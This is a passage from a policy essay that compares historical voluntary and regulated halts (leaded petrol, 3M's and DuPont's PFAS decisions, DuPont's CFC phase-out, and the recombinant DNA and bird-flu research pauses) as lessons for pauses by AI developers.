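In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated how much childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015. They began with blood tests of 11,616 children aged one to five in national surveys from 1976 to 2016. Because no comparable surveys existed before 1976, they measured how closely blood lead had followed sales of leaded petrol between 1976 and 1993, and used that relationship to estimate children's blood lead back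 to 1940.

They divided the children born in each year into seven bands of blood lead. For each band they took an average IQ loss from earlier studies of children in several countries, and multiplied it by the number of people in the band.

They concluded that 170 million people, more than half the population, had blood lead levels in early childhood above 5 micrograms per decilitre, the level at which US health authorities recommended action in 2015. They estimated the total loss at 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points.

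These figures cover lead from every source, including paint and water pipes, though the researchers consider petrol the main one from the 1940s to the late 1980s. The estimate for the worst-affected group is less certain than it looks, because those children were nearly five or older when the surveys began, and their blood lead levels come mostly from the model. But the total leaves out damage to health, people who had died by 2015 and everyone outside the United States. Later work by the same team linked childhood lead exposure to poorer mental health, with the greatest harm among people born from 1965 to 1980, according to Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024).

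### Was the evidence of 1926 too uncertain?

The companies' best defence is that capable, publicly funded scientists looked for illness in 1925 and did not find it. They also could not have detected a loss of a few IQ points. Strong evidence of such harm came only in the 1970s, when the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues collected baby teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren and found that those with more lead in their teeth did worse at school. This defence is reasonable for letting some sales resume in 1926 but weak for the next 40 years, because the committee had said what remained uncertain and how to investigate it.

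The government could have tested for chronic harm without keeping all leaded petrol off the market for decades. It could have allowed sales in a few cities and repeated the committee's blood and stool tests there every few years, with children included. Those tests were sensitive enough to find extra lead in garage workers after about two years, so they might well have shown whether lead was building up in other people.

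There was an independent investigation during the suspension, but no independent monitor took over when it ended. The government's proposed rules called for regular tests of at least 40 men who mixed the additive into petrol, with the results going to the Surgeon General. The rules included no similar tests for drivers, garage workers or children.

Nobody had decided in advance which findings would keep leaded petrol off the market. The committee could recommend a ban, but it had no agreed limit for how much lead people could safely store in their bodies. When it found extra lead in garage workers, it could treat the result as acceptable because the men were not yet ill. Kehoe's promise to stop had the same flaw, because it did not specify how much evidence would be enough or who would decide. These omissions also matter in judging the pauses by AI developers in section 10.

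Uncertainty was a weaker reason to resume sales because there were other ways to prevent knock, although Ethyl's backers told the public there were none. In September 1925, while the additive was off the market, Frank Howard of Standard Oil wrote privately to Kettering that blends of petrol and benzene were "equal or superior" to Ethyl's fuel in preventing knock. Benzene is poisonous, and alcohol would have been needed in far larger quantities than lead. But refiners were already selling benzene blends, and two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol in motor fuel, so a longer wait would have been much less of a burden on motorists than the companies claimed.

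## PFAS: one manufacturer stopped and another began production

In May 2000, 3M, the American manufacturer of Scotch tape and Post-it notes, announced that it would stop making two long-lasting industrial chemicals. DuPont, which bought one of them from 3M to make Teflon, was producing that chemical itself in North Carolina by the end of 2002. By contrast, when Ethyl suspended sales of tetraethyl lead in 1925, no other company could supply its customers.

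### Chemicals that stay in the blood

PFOS and PFOA belong to a family of more than 12,000 chemicals called PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances). PFAS repel oil and water and withstand heat, so manufacturers have used them since the 1940s in non-stick pans, stain-resistant carpets, food packaging and firefighting foam. Their carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong that the chemicals hardly break down in nature, so journalists call them "forever chemicals".

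PFOS came mainly from 3M's stain repellent Scotchgard and related coatings and foams. PFOA, also known as C8, helped DuPont control the reaction that produces Teflon. Both build up in the body. In 2000 the EPA estimated that half of the PFOS in a person's blood would remain after four years.

The best evidence on PFOA's effects comes from the area around DuPont's Washington Works plant in West Virginia, which contaminated the drinking water of about 70,000 people. An independent panel of scientists, funded through a legal settlement, reported by 2012 that PFOA had a probable link to kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PFOA as a cause of cancer in humans and PFOS as a possible one.

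### What the companies knew

*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compares 39 internal industry documents from 1961 to 2006 with the research available to the public. In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology, Dorothy Hood, reported that chemicals used to make Teflon enlarged rats' livers at low doses, and recommended handling them "with extreme care". By 1970 DuPont's laboratory had found PFOA highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed. In 1979 the laboratory gave two dogs a single dose of PFOA's ammonium salt, and both died within two days.

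The evidence from workers was less clear. In 1978 DuPont's plant doctor found that an unusually large share of employees who worked near Teflon had raised liver enzymes. The company sent the samples to two laboratories, adopted the looser of their definitions of "normal", and decided that there was no conclusive evidence of a problem. In 1981, after 3M told DuPont that PFOA had caused eye defects in unborn rats, DuPont looked at the babies of seven or eight exposed employees (accounts differ). Two of the babies had eye or nose defects. Two cases are too few to establish a cause, but DuPont moved women out of the PFOA unit while telling staff that it knew of no evidence that the chemical caused birth defects.

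3M found PFOS and PFOA in fish in the 1970s, according to *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, a 2026 review. Some of the company's findings became public. In 1980 its medical director published a study showing that fluorine compounds persisted in workers' blood, though he reported no ill effects.

In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water near Washington Works and found PFOA in it. The company later set a guideline of 1 part per billion for the community's exposure, then raised it to 150 when test results exceeded the original figure. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure further. Executives refused, deciding to "do the study after we are sued" (Shapira and Zingales 2026, *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*).

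Robert Bilott, a lawyer who sued DuPont, obtained the 39 documents through litigation, so they are unlikely to be a balanced sample of the company's files. A DuPont memo from 1984 recorded a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". By then DuPont had good evidence that the chemical was toxic to animals and that its neighbours were drinking it, but much weaker evidence that they would become ill. In 1988 DuPont learned that PFOA caused cancer in animals and might do so in people. It is difficult to argue that the danger fell outside section 1's definition of a known harm after that.

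### Why 3M stopped

In a 1998 study for 3M, most offspring of rats given regular doses of PFOS died within four days. 3M gave the EPA its data, and on 16 May 2000, after negotiations with the agency, it announced that it would end the whole line of chemistry that produced PFOS and PFOA. The affected products brought in about 2% of its nearly $16 billion in annual sales, according to 3M (2000). The company planned to stop most production by the end of that year but did not finish until 2002.

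3M and the EPA gave different accounts of the decision. In an internal 3M email, *The New York Times Article Today about the EPA's Version*, Sloan (2000) passed on a newspaper report in which EPA officials said they had pressed the company and would have acted to remove the product if 3M had not done so. 3M insisted that it had decided voluntarily. Its medical director, Larry Zobel, said, "This isn't a health issue now, and it won't be a health issue."

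The EPA's threat was weaker than it sounded. On the day of the announcement, the agency's Charles Auer wrote to officials in other countries that continued production of PFOS was unacceptable, but that regulation "would have been difficult and time consuming at best" (*Phaseout of PFOS*, Auer 2000). This suggests that 3M gave up the business well before the government could have forced it to. The halt was therefore voluntary in section 1's sense, and it surprised many in the industry (Higgins 2003). It was also affordable, and 3M's shares rose slightly in the days after the announcement.

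### DuPont starts its own production

DuPont had bought PFOA from 3M since 1951. On its website, DuPont says that it began making the chemical in 2002 "to maintain continuity for customers with critical applications", that no replacements existed, and that it did not believe PFOA harmed anyone's health. But in a 1993 DuPont memo, quoted in Mother Jones' *Coming Clean* (2001), the company welcomed a possible alternative that accumulated far less in the livers of mice. That result did not show that the alternative would work in an industrial process, but by 2002 DuPont had known for nine years that a substitute might be possible.

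The new plant, at DuPont's Fayetteville Works, started up in late 2002. DuPont's *Biennial Report for the Manufacture of APFO* (APFO is PFOA's ammonium salt) informed the EPA that tests in 2003 had found no measurable PFOA in the plant's air emissions or in the site's discharge to the Cape Fear River. But in 2004 the groundwater in one monitoring well contained 1.53 parts per billion of PFOA, about 380 times the limit the EPA later set for drinking water, though nobody drank from that well. DuPont blamed an old leak from a different part of the site. The public learned of the contamination only in May 2005, according to the PFAS Project.

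DuPont was 3M's customer and began making PFOA because it had lost its supplier, whereas in section 1's two-firm example a competitor expands when the other firm stops. The public version of DuPont's report leaves out how much PFOA the plant made, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate what share of 3M's output DuPont replaced.

3M did not stop using PFOA immediately, because its subsidiary Dyneon still needed it to make plastics similar to Teflon. Dyneon was not close to eliminating it until around 2008, judging by the company announcement in Thomasnet's *New Dyneon Emulsifier Eliminates APFO from Production of Fluoropolymers*.

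### What happened to total production

3M's halt seems to have greatly reduced world production of PFOS, though production can only be estimated. The EPA put annual production of PFOS and its relatives at under 5,000 tonnes in 2000, with 3M the dominant producer. Alexander Paul, Kevin Jones and Andrew Sweetman later estimated that output fell to roughly 1,000 tonnes a year after 3M left. Some production moved abroad. Chinese companies made less than 50 tonnes a year before 2004 and more than 200 tonnes in 2006, about half of it for export, but that was a small fraction of what 3M had given up.

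PFOA was a much smaller business, with about 260 tonnes produced worldwide in 1999, most of it by 3M. DuPont's new plant replaced at least part of that output. As Western and Japanese companies later withdrew, manufacturers in China, Russia and India went on using PFOA. In a 2014 inventory, Zhanyun Wang and colleagues found that the main industrial sources of PFOA and similar chemicals had shifted towards Asia. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, restricted PFOS in 2009 and added PFOA in 2019, both with exemptions.

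Blood tests measure the effect of 3M's decision more directly. In US national surveys, average PFOS levels were about 32% lower in 2003–04 than in 1999–2000, and PFOA levels were about 25% lower. 3M's decision is the most likely cause, because no federal limit or industry-wide programme was in force yet. A unilateral halt can therefore do considerable good when the company that stops dominates the market and most of its customers can use substitutes. DuPont, however, could not easily do without PFOA, or did not want to, and it had the expertise to make its own.

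The substitutes were often other PFAS. 3M reformulated Scotchgard with a related chemical that leaves the body faster, so the fall in PFOS overstates the fall in people's exposure to PFAS as a whole.

### The 2006 programme and GenX

In December 2005 DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement with the EPA for failing to disclose what it knew about PFOA. The following month the agency asked eight companies, including DuPont and 3M/Dyneon, to cut PFOA and related chemicals in their emissions and products by 95% by 2010, and to work towards eliminating them by 2015. All eight had agreed by 1 March 2006. According to interim results carried by Thomasnet, Daikin, DuPont, 3M/Dyneon and Solvay Solexis had met the 95% target. EPA's *Fact Sheet* reports that all eight companies say they met the goals. Most switched to other chemicals, and some left the PFAS business.

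These results rest largely on the companies' own figures. The companies reported percentages in public and gave the EPA the details in confidence. They also measured their cuts from different starting years. In EPA's *PFOA Stewardship Program Baseline Year Summary Report*, Arkema gave its starting emissions in the United States only as a range, from 10,000 to 100,000 kilograms. A 95% cut could have left anything from 500 to 5,000 kilograms a year. But a complete end to production is easier to verify than a percentage cut, and the EPA states that the eight companies have phased out making and importing PFOA in the United States.

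The programme gave its eight participants nearly a decade to stop using PFOA together. No participant had to fear that the other seven would take its customers by continuing to use PFOA, and together they had developed more than 150 replacement chemicals by the time of the interim results. Companies outside the programme did not promise to stop, and the EPA notes that they may still produce or import PFOA.

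DuPont kept its promise about PFOA, but the promise covered only the chemicals that the EPA had named. DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, another PFAS, which it also made at Fayetteville. GenX leaves the body faster than PFOA, but it caused tumours in laboratory rats, and scientists are still unsure of its long-term effects on people. In 2017 residents of Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that GenX from the plant had reached their drinking water through the Cape Fear River. The EPA set a limit of 10 parts per trillion for GenX in 2024, compared with 4 for PFOA, and announced a year later that it would withdraw the GenX limit.

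3M also continued to make other PFAS for two decades. In December 2022 it announced that it would leave the business by the end of 2025, giving up about $1.3 billion in annual sales (Fortune, 2022). By then it faced some 2,000 lawsuits, and six months later it agreed to pay US water suppliers at least $10.3 billion. Fortune describes the lawsuits as a result of the first phase-out. If that is right, 3M's experience would discourage other companies from stopping early. But according to Shapira and Zingales, Minnesota's case against 3M had stalled, and it progressed largely because of evidence from the litigation against DuPont, a company that had not stopped.

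### What the penalty was worth in 1984

Shapira and Zingales, whose analysis first circulated in 2017, ask whether DuPont's shareholders gained from the pollution. They focus on a meeting in May 1984, held after the company had found PFOA in local tap water. Executives considered whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping, but the executives chose to carry on, and production more than doubled.

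DuPont estimated that giving up PFOA would put $100–200 million a year in profit at risk. Shapira and Zingales estimate that these profits were worth about $1.1 billion in 1984, assuming that they would have grown with inflation until 2013 and discounting them at about 17% a year because they were risky.

The incinerator was cheap by comparison. According to the memo on the meeting, it would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. At a discount rate of 5.6%, the interest rate after inflation, those costs have a present value of $18.8 million.

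Shapira and Zingales then add up what DuPont eventually paid and discount it at 9.8%, the 1984 interest rate on short-term government debt. At that rate, a dollar due in 2017 was worth less than five cents in 1984.

| Payment | Year | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State fine | 1997 | $0.2 million | Under $0.1 million |
| Settlement with residents | 2005 | $107 million | $15 million |
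| Health study and medical monitoring | 2005 | About $350 million | $49 million |
| Settlement with the EPA | 2005 | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| Settlement of about 3,500 injury claims | 2017 | $671 million | $31 million |
| Total | | About $1.1 billion | About $97 million |

They round the total to $100 million. If the incinerator would have prevented these penalties, it was worth buying only if

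probability of detection × $100 million > $18.8 million

or, in other words, if DuPont thought it had at least a 19% chance of being caught.

Shapira and Zingales estimate the harm at $369 million in 1984 dollars, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people nearby. The incinerator would have been worthwhile for society even if that figure were ten times too high. DuPont would have found it worth buying if it had expected to bear just 5% or so of the harm.

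A complete halt would not have been profitable at any probability of detection. Even if punishment had been certain, it would have cost $100 million, against $1.1 billion in profits. A company concerned only with its shareholders would not have given up PFOA unless the penalties had been about 11 times as large or had come much sooner.

### How firm the 19% is

Shapira and Zingales argue that detection seemed less than 19% likely in 1984 because it depended on four lucky events. The first farmers to sue found Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew what to look for. DuPont's lawyers wrote candid emails before they understood that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people instead of sharing it out. If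 each event had an independent 50% chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time.

This argument is weaker than the rest of the calculation. Any one route to discovery looks unlikely in hindsight, but there may have been many others. 3M's disclosures to the EPA, for instance, were independent of Bilott. Several of the four events also explain the size of the penalty better than they explain how the pollution was detected. Without those events, DuPont might still have paid something, perhaps sooner.

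The 19% also depends on several assumptions that can be varied one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Chance of detection above which the incinerator pays |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| The incinerator runs only until 2013, instead of forever | 15% |
| It prevents only half of the penalties | 38% |
| DuPont also loses business worth as much as the penalties | 9% |
| Every penalty arrives ten years earlier | 7% |
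| The interest rate is 13.5%, the 10-year government rate in 1984 | 27% |

Penalties after 2017 have surprisingly little effect on the threshold. In 2023 DuPont and two companies descended from it agreed to pay water suppliers $1.185 billion. Discounted at 9.8% a year, that was worth only about $31 million in 1984, and including it would reduce the threshold to about 14%. Earlier detection has a much larger effect.

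Shapira and Zingales leave out damage to DuPont's reputation. That reputation was excellent, and the company's later retreat from ozone-destroying chemicals (section 7) helped to maintain it. Shapira and Zingales justify the omission partly on the grounds that most of the directors of 1984 had retired or died by the time the news broke, and that they found no press coverage blaming any of those directors for PFOA.

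They also assume that the executives foresaw the penalties correctly and cared only about shareholders. There is no evidence that anyone at the meeting did this calculation. Some executives may have believed the memo's assurance that low doses were harmless, although DuPont staff called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue". The calculation shows only that a well-informed company could have made the same choice for profit, not that DuPont did.

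The same reasoning helps to explain DuPont's decision in 2002. By then the farmers had sued, the EPA was investigating PFOA, and detection was no longer in doubt. DuPont reported that it had kept emissions from the new plant's chimneys too low to measure, so it was paying for the kind of safeguard it had rejected in 1984. It did not stop, because Teflon was still profitable even after the threat of penalties had made pollution expensive.

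## CFCs and gene splicing: two halts that took place

In March 1988, fourteen years before it began making PFOA (section 6), DuPont announced that it would stop making another family of fluorine chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), because they damaged the ozone layer. DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs and had promised in 1975 to stop if the evidence warranted it. Molecular biologists had gone further in 1974, when they suspended some of their own experiments before anyone knew whether the work was dangerous.

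### The ozone theory and DuPont's promise

Thomas Midgley, who had introduced lead into petrol, led the General Motors team that developed CFCs in the late 1920s. The chemicals were cheap, did not burn and were not poisonous, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronic parts. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air.

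Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would eventually happen to them. In a 1974 paper in *Nature*, they argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each atom then goes through two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone, and the second frees the chlorine atom to react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

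In 1975, DuPont had more than half of the US capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). On 30 June that year, it said in a *New York Times* advertisement that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some CFCs caused a health hazard by depleting ozone. *Du Pont*, a 1997 paper by the campaign group Greenpeace, cites this promise alongside a trade magazine's report two weeks later that DuPont's chairman had called the ozone depletion theory "a science fiction tale".

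The promise had the same gaps as Robert Kehoe's promise about leaded petrol (section 5), and also supported an argument for delay. DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for research results, and it and other manufacturers contributed $3–5 million to the research. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

### From the aerosol ban to the ozone hole

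Some of DuPont's customers acted before the federal government did. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the fifth largest American maker of aerosol sprays, said it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported Molina and Rowland's theory but advised the government to postpone regulation. Federal agencies proposed a phase-out the next month anyway, and a ban on most aerosol uses took effect in 1978.

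Aerosols had accounted for as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business. Losing this market left American manufacturers with too much capacity, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade. European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols, but they had little chance of taking over the lost American sales because CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price and American spray makers were switching to other propellants. World CFC production stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983.

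In 1980, after the Academy had forecast an eventual ozone loss of 16%, the EPA proposed extending controls to other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist this. A 1981 chemical industry assessment, kept by UNEP, includes three research groups' estimates of how much ozone had changed during the 1970s. All three groups, one of them at DuPont, found a slight increase that was not statistically significant. This did not contradict the theory that CFCs deplete ozone, because the assessment's own calculations showed no significant change before 2000.

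In 1982 and 1983 the Academy lowered its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Its chemists had identified several, but these were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. The INSEAD business school case study *DuPont's Choice* (2026) asks why the company did not turn to science, innovation and cooperation with government in the early 1970s. Part of the answer is that nobody would buy a more expensive refrigerant while CFCs were on sale.

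In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over one of their stations had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted a loss that large or rapid, and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine or natural causes explained it. CFC production was growing again, and in June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they examined. They advised limiting production to its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

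That September DuPont publicly supported a limit on worldwide emissions, although it still saw no immediate hazard at current levels. It estimated that substitutes could be available in volume in about five years if companies had an incentive to develop them. It also argued that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". By section 1's definition, DuPont knew of the harm by then at the latest, though its evidence mainly concerned the effects of further growth.

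In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. DuPont supported the treaty, partly because it expected US law to be stricter without one, and partly because American officials had assured it that European producers would gain no advantage.

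### Three weeks in March 1988

In February 1988 three US senators reminded DuPont of its 1975 promise and asked it to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. He wrote that the scientific evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions".

On 14 March the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously. The next day the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists organised by NASA, reported that ozone over much of the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont almost completely eliminate CFC production, and senior managers quickly agreed. DuPont announced the decision on 24 March, 20 days after Heckert's refusal.

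When DuPont first committed to phasing out CFCs, it set no timetable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. The following month, 15 makers of foam food packaging promised to switch to safer substitutes by the end of the year. In January 1990 DuPont told Congress that bringing the deadline forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", in testimony quoted by the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. Less than two years later, the company chose 1996 as its own deadline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). It later planned to finish by the end of 1994, but the EPA asked it to continue for another year so that drivers could have their old air conditioners serviced.

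### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont attributed its decision to the evidence. One of its managers, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week the company decided.

| Date | Evidence of ozone loss | DuPont's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–80 | The National Academy forecasts an eventual loss of 16% | Helps to organise resistance to wider controls |
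| 1982–83 | The Academy lowers its forecast to 2–4% | Stops funding research on substitutes in this period |
| 1986 | DuPont's scientists forecast significant loss if production grows | Supports a worldwide limit |
| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel measures a loss of 1.7–3% | Announces a phase-out |

The ozone loss measured in 1988 was much smaller than the one forecast in 1979, but it had already happened, and sooner than the models had predicted. DuPont could no longer argue that there was time to wait for more research.

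DuPont was giving up less than it seemed, because the treaty would have forced it to halve its production anyway and the panel's findings made further cuts likely. By September the head of the EPA was saying that countries must go beyond the protocol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). Mike Harris of ICI, a British competitor, considered DuPont's announcement only a small step, since it had been clear for some time that these CFCs would eventually disappear.

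Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont made the crucial decision in 1986, largely for commercial reasons. The two most common CFCs were no longer very profitable. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the expertise to make them. Refrigerator manufacturers could accept the higher price because the refrigerant was a small part of their costs, but they had no reason to pay it unless governments restricted CFCs.

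A change to the two-firm example in section 1 shows how this could lead a company to support a treaty but not to stop alone. Suppose that neither firm bears any of the harm (*s* = 0), and that each could earn 12 from a substitute, but only if nobody sold the old product. If both firms continue selling the old product, each earns 10. If only one switches, it earns nothing and its rival earns 16. The firms are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma even though the harm costs them nothing, and each would earn 2 more under a treaty that made both switch.

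This explains DuPont's position in 1986 well but is less convincing about what happened in 1988. DuPont had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA was advocating ten. A company confident of large profits from substitutes would have had less reason to go slowly. Some of the expected profits also failed to appear. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or eliminated the need for cleaning, which undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC trade. Congress also taxed CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

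DuPont could also afford to stop, because CFCs brought in about 2% of its sales. 3M and CVS gave up roughly the same share of theirs, whereas BP's planned cut affected its main business.

The size of the CFC business and the prospects for substitutes did not change between 4 and 24 March, and the Senate's vote had been widely expected. The panel's report was the main new development, so it is the best explanation for the timing. It may have convinced managers that CFCs were dangerous or that governments would soon ban them, but the record does not show which. The treaty, the substitutes and CFCs' small share of sales help to explain why managers accepted the advice within days, while tobacco executives had rejected much stronger evidence for decades.

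### What the promise contributed

The 1975 promise alone did not make DuPont stop, since Heckert refused to act on it less than three weeks before the company reversed its position. Between the promise and the phase-out announcement, the world's manufacturers made roughly 9 million tonnes of the two main CFCs, which stay in the atmosphere for about 50 to 100 years. DuPont had also made no promise to prepare for stopping. It could have replaced CFCs sooner if it had continued its research on substitutes after the early 1980s.

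The promise did give the senators a public standard to hold the company to. DuPont's claim that it would follow the science also gave it a reason to fund atmospheric research and employ people such as McFarland, whose advice managers trusted when the panel reported. DuPont might have done both anyway, to prepare for arguments with regulators. AI developers have made conditional promises with some of the same gaps (section 9).

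DuPont's decision would have achieved much less without the treaty. CFC use was growing quickly in developing countries, whose producers could have replaced much of what the richer countries gave up. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed on $695 million for the fund for the next three years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

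The treaty's members can also check each other's compliance by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries said they were producing almost none of it. A later study traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell again.

### The ozone layer in 2026

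The Ozone Secretariat calculates that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Levels of these chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their levels before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

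The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to this recovery because it depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026), the United Nations weather agency, ranks the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992. NOAA (2026), its American counterpart, reports that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. An unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, made it larger. The hole would have been roughly 3 to 5 million square kilometres larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000.

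An exemption in the treaty may delay the ozone layer's recovery. Companies can still use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) projects that 3.6% will escape if current practices continue. That would postpone recovery from 2066 to 2073, according to SciTechDaily. Many CFC substitutes also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments amended the treaty in 2016 to reduce their use.

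### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and multiply it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA or gene splicing. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked him what would happen if the altered bacteria infected people, and he postponed the experiment.

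In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, writing for a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, asked scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write safety guidelines, and proposed an international meeting for early the next year.

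The moratorium lasted about seven months, and scientists everywhere appear to have observed it. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier experiments would require specially equipped laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits.

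In June 1976, the NIH published guidelines based on this approach for the research it funded, and other federal agencies soon adopted them. The NIH began relaxing them in 1978, as experience and further research made the original fears look exaggerated. The biologists had therefore stopped because of a suspected harm, without the good evidence that section 1 requires for a known harm.

### Why the moratorium held

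Only a few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and most of their leaders knew each other. A scientist who ignored the moratorium would have had to publish the results to get any credit, which would have revealed the breach. Most of the laboratories also depended on public money, so they had good reason not to offend the agencies that funded them. Laboratory staff would probably have been the first to catch a dangerous infection, so the scientists themselves bore an unusually large share of the risk.

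Biologists also gave up little. They could continue with most other research, and they knew that a meeting within months would decide what happened next. Everyone's experiments were on hold, so nobody lost ground to a rival. Little money was at stake, since Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the technique, did not exist until April 1976.

Commercial competition soon strained the rules further. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing to clone the gene for insulin, a potentially valuable drug. They used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the resulting clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the breach only when *Science* reported it that autumn. Private companies did not have to follow the NIH guidelines, though most said they did so voluntarily.

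### Scientists deciding for everyone else

Critics objected that the scientists who wanted to do the experiments had also judged their safety. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that "scientists alone" had imposed the moratorium and lifted it. The organisers had also limited the meeting to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. The scholars Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha later argued that this narrow agenda made a social question, about what kind of research people wanted, look like a technical one.

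Sixteen journalists attended the Asilomar meeting, and the scientists had raised the alarm themselves when few outsiders understood the technique. But a later dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggests that they could have involved the public more. In 1976 the city council suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board of local residents. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work proceed with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required. These non-specialists had reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, and their review gave the experiments a legitimacy that Asilomar could not.

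### Bird flu and mirror-image bacteria

Two later halts in biology help to test which of these conditions matter.

| | Recombinant DNA | Bird flu | Mirror-image bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 1974 | January 2012 | December 2024 |
| Planned end | A meeting within months | After 60 days | None, unless there is strong evidence of safety |
| Actual length | About 7 months | About a year | Continuing at the end of 2025 |
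| Ability to do the work | Already existed | Already existed | At least a decade away in 2024 |

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. After an outcry over the danger of an accident or deliberate misuse, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such work. They extended it while governments considered new rules, and ended it in January 2013, except in countries that had not yet decided on conditions for the research.

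The bird-flu researchers had almost all the advantages that had helped the biologists of 1974, including few laboratories, public funders and little commercial pressure. Their pause lasted six times as long as planned, so a short deadline may matter more for getting people to agree to a halt than for keeping them to it. But the researchers, like the biologists, had set the terms themselves, and the pause did not settle which experiments were worth the risk. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new work of this kind on flu and two other viruses. It lifted that restriction in December 2017.

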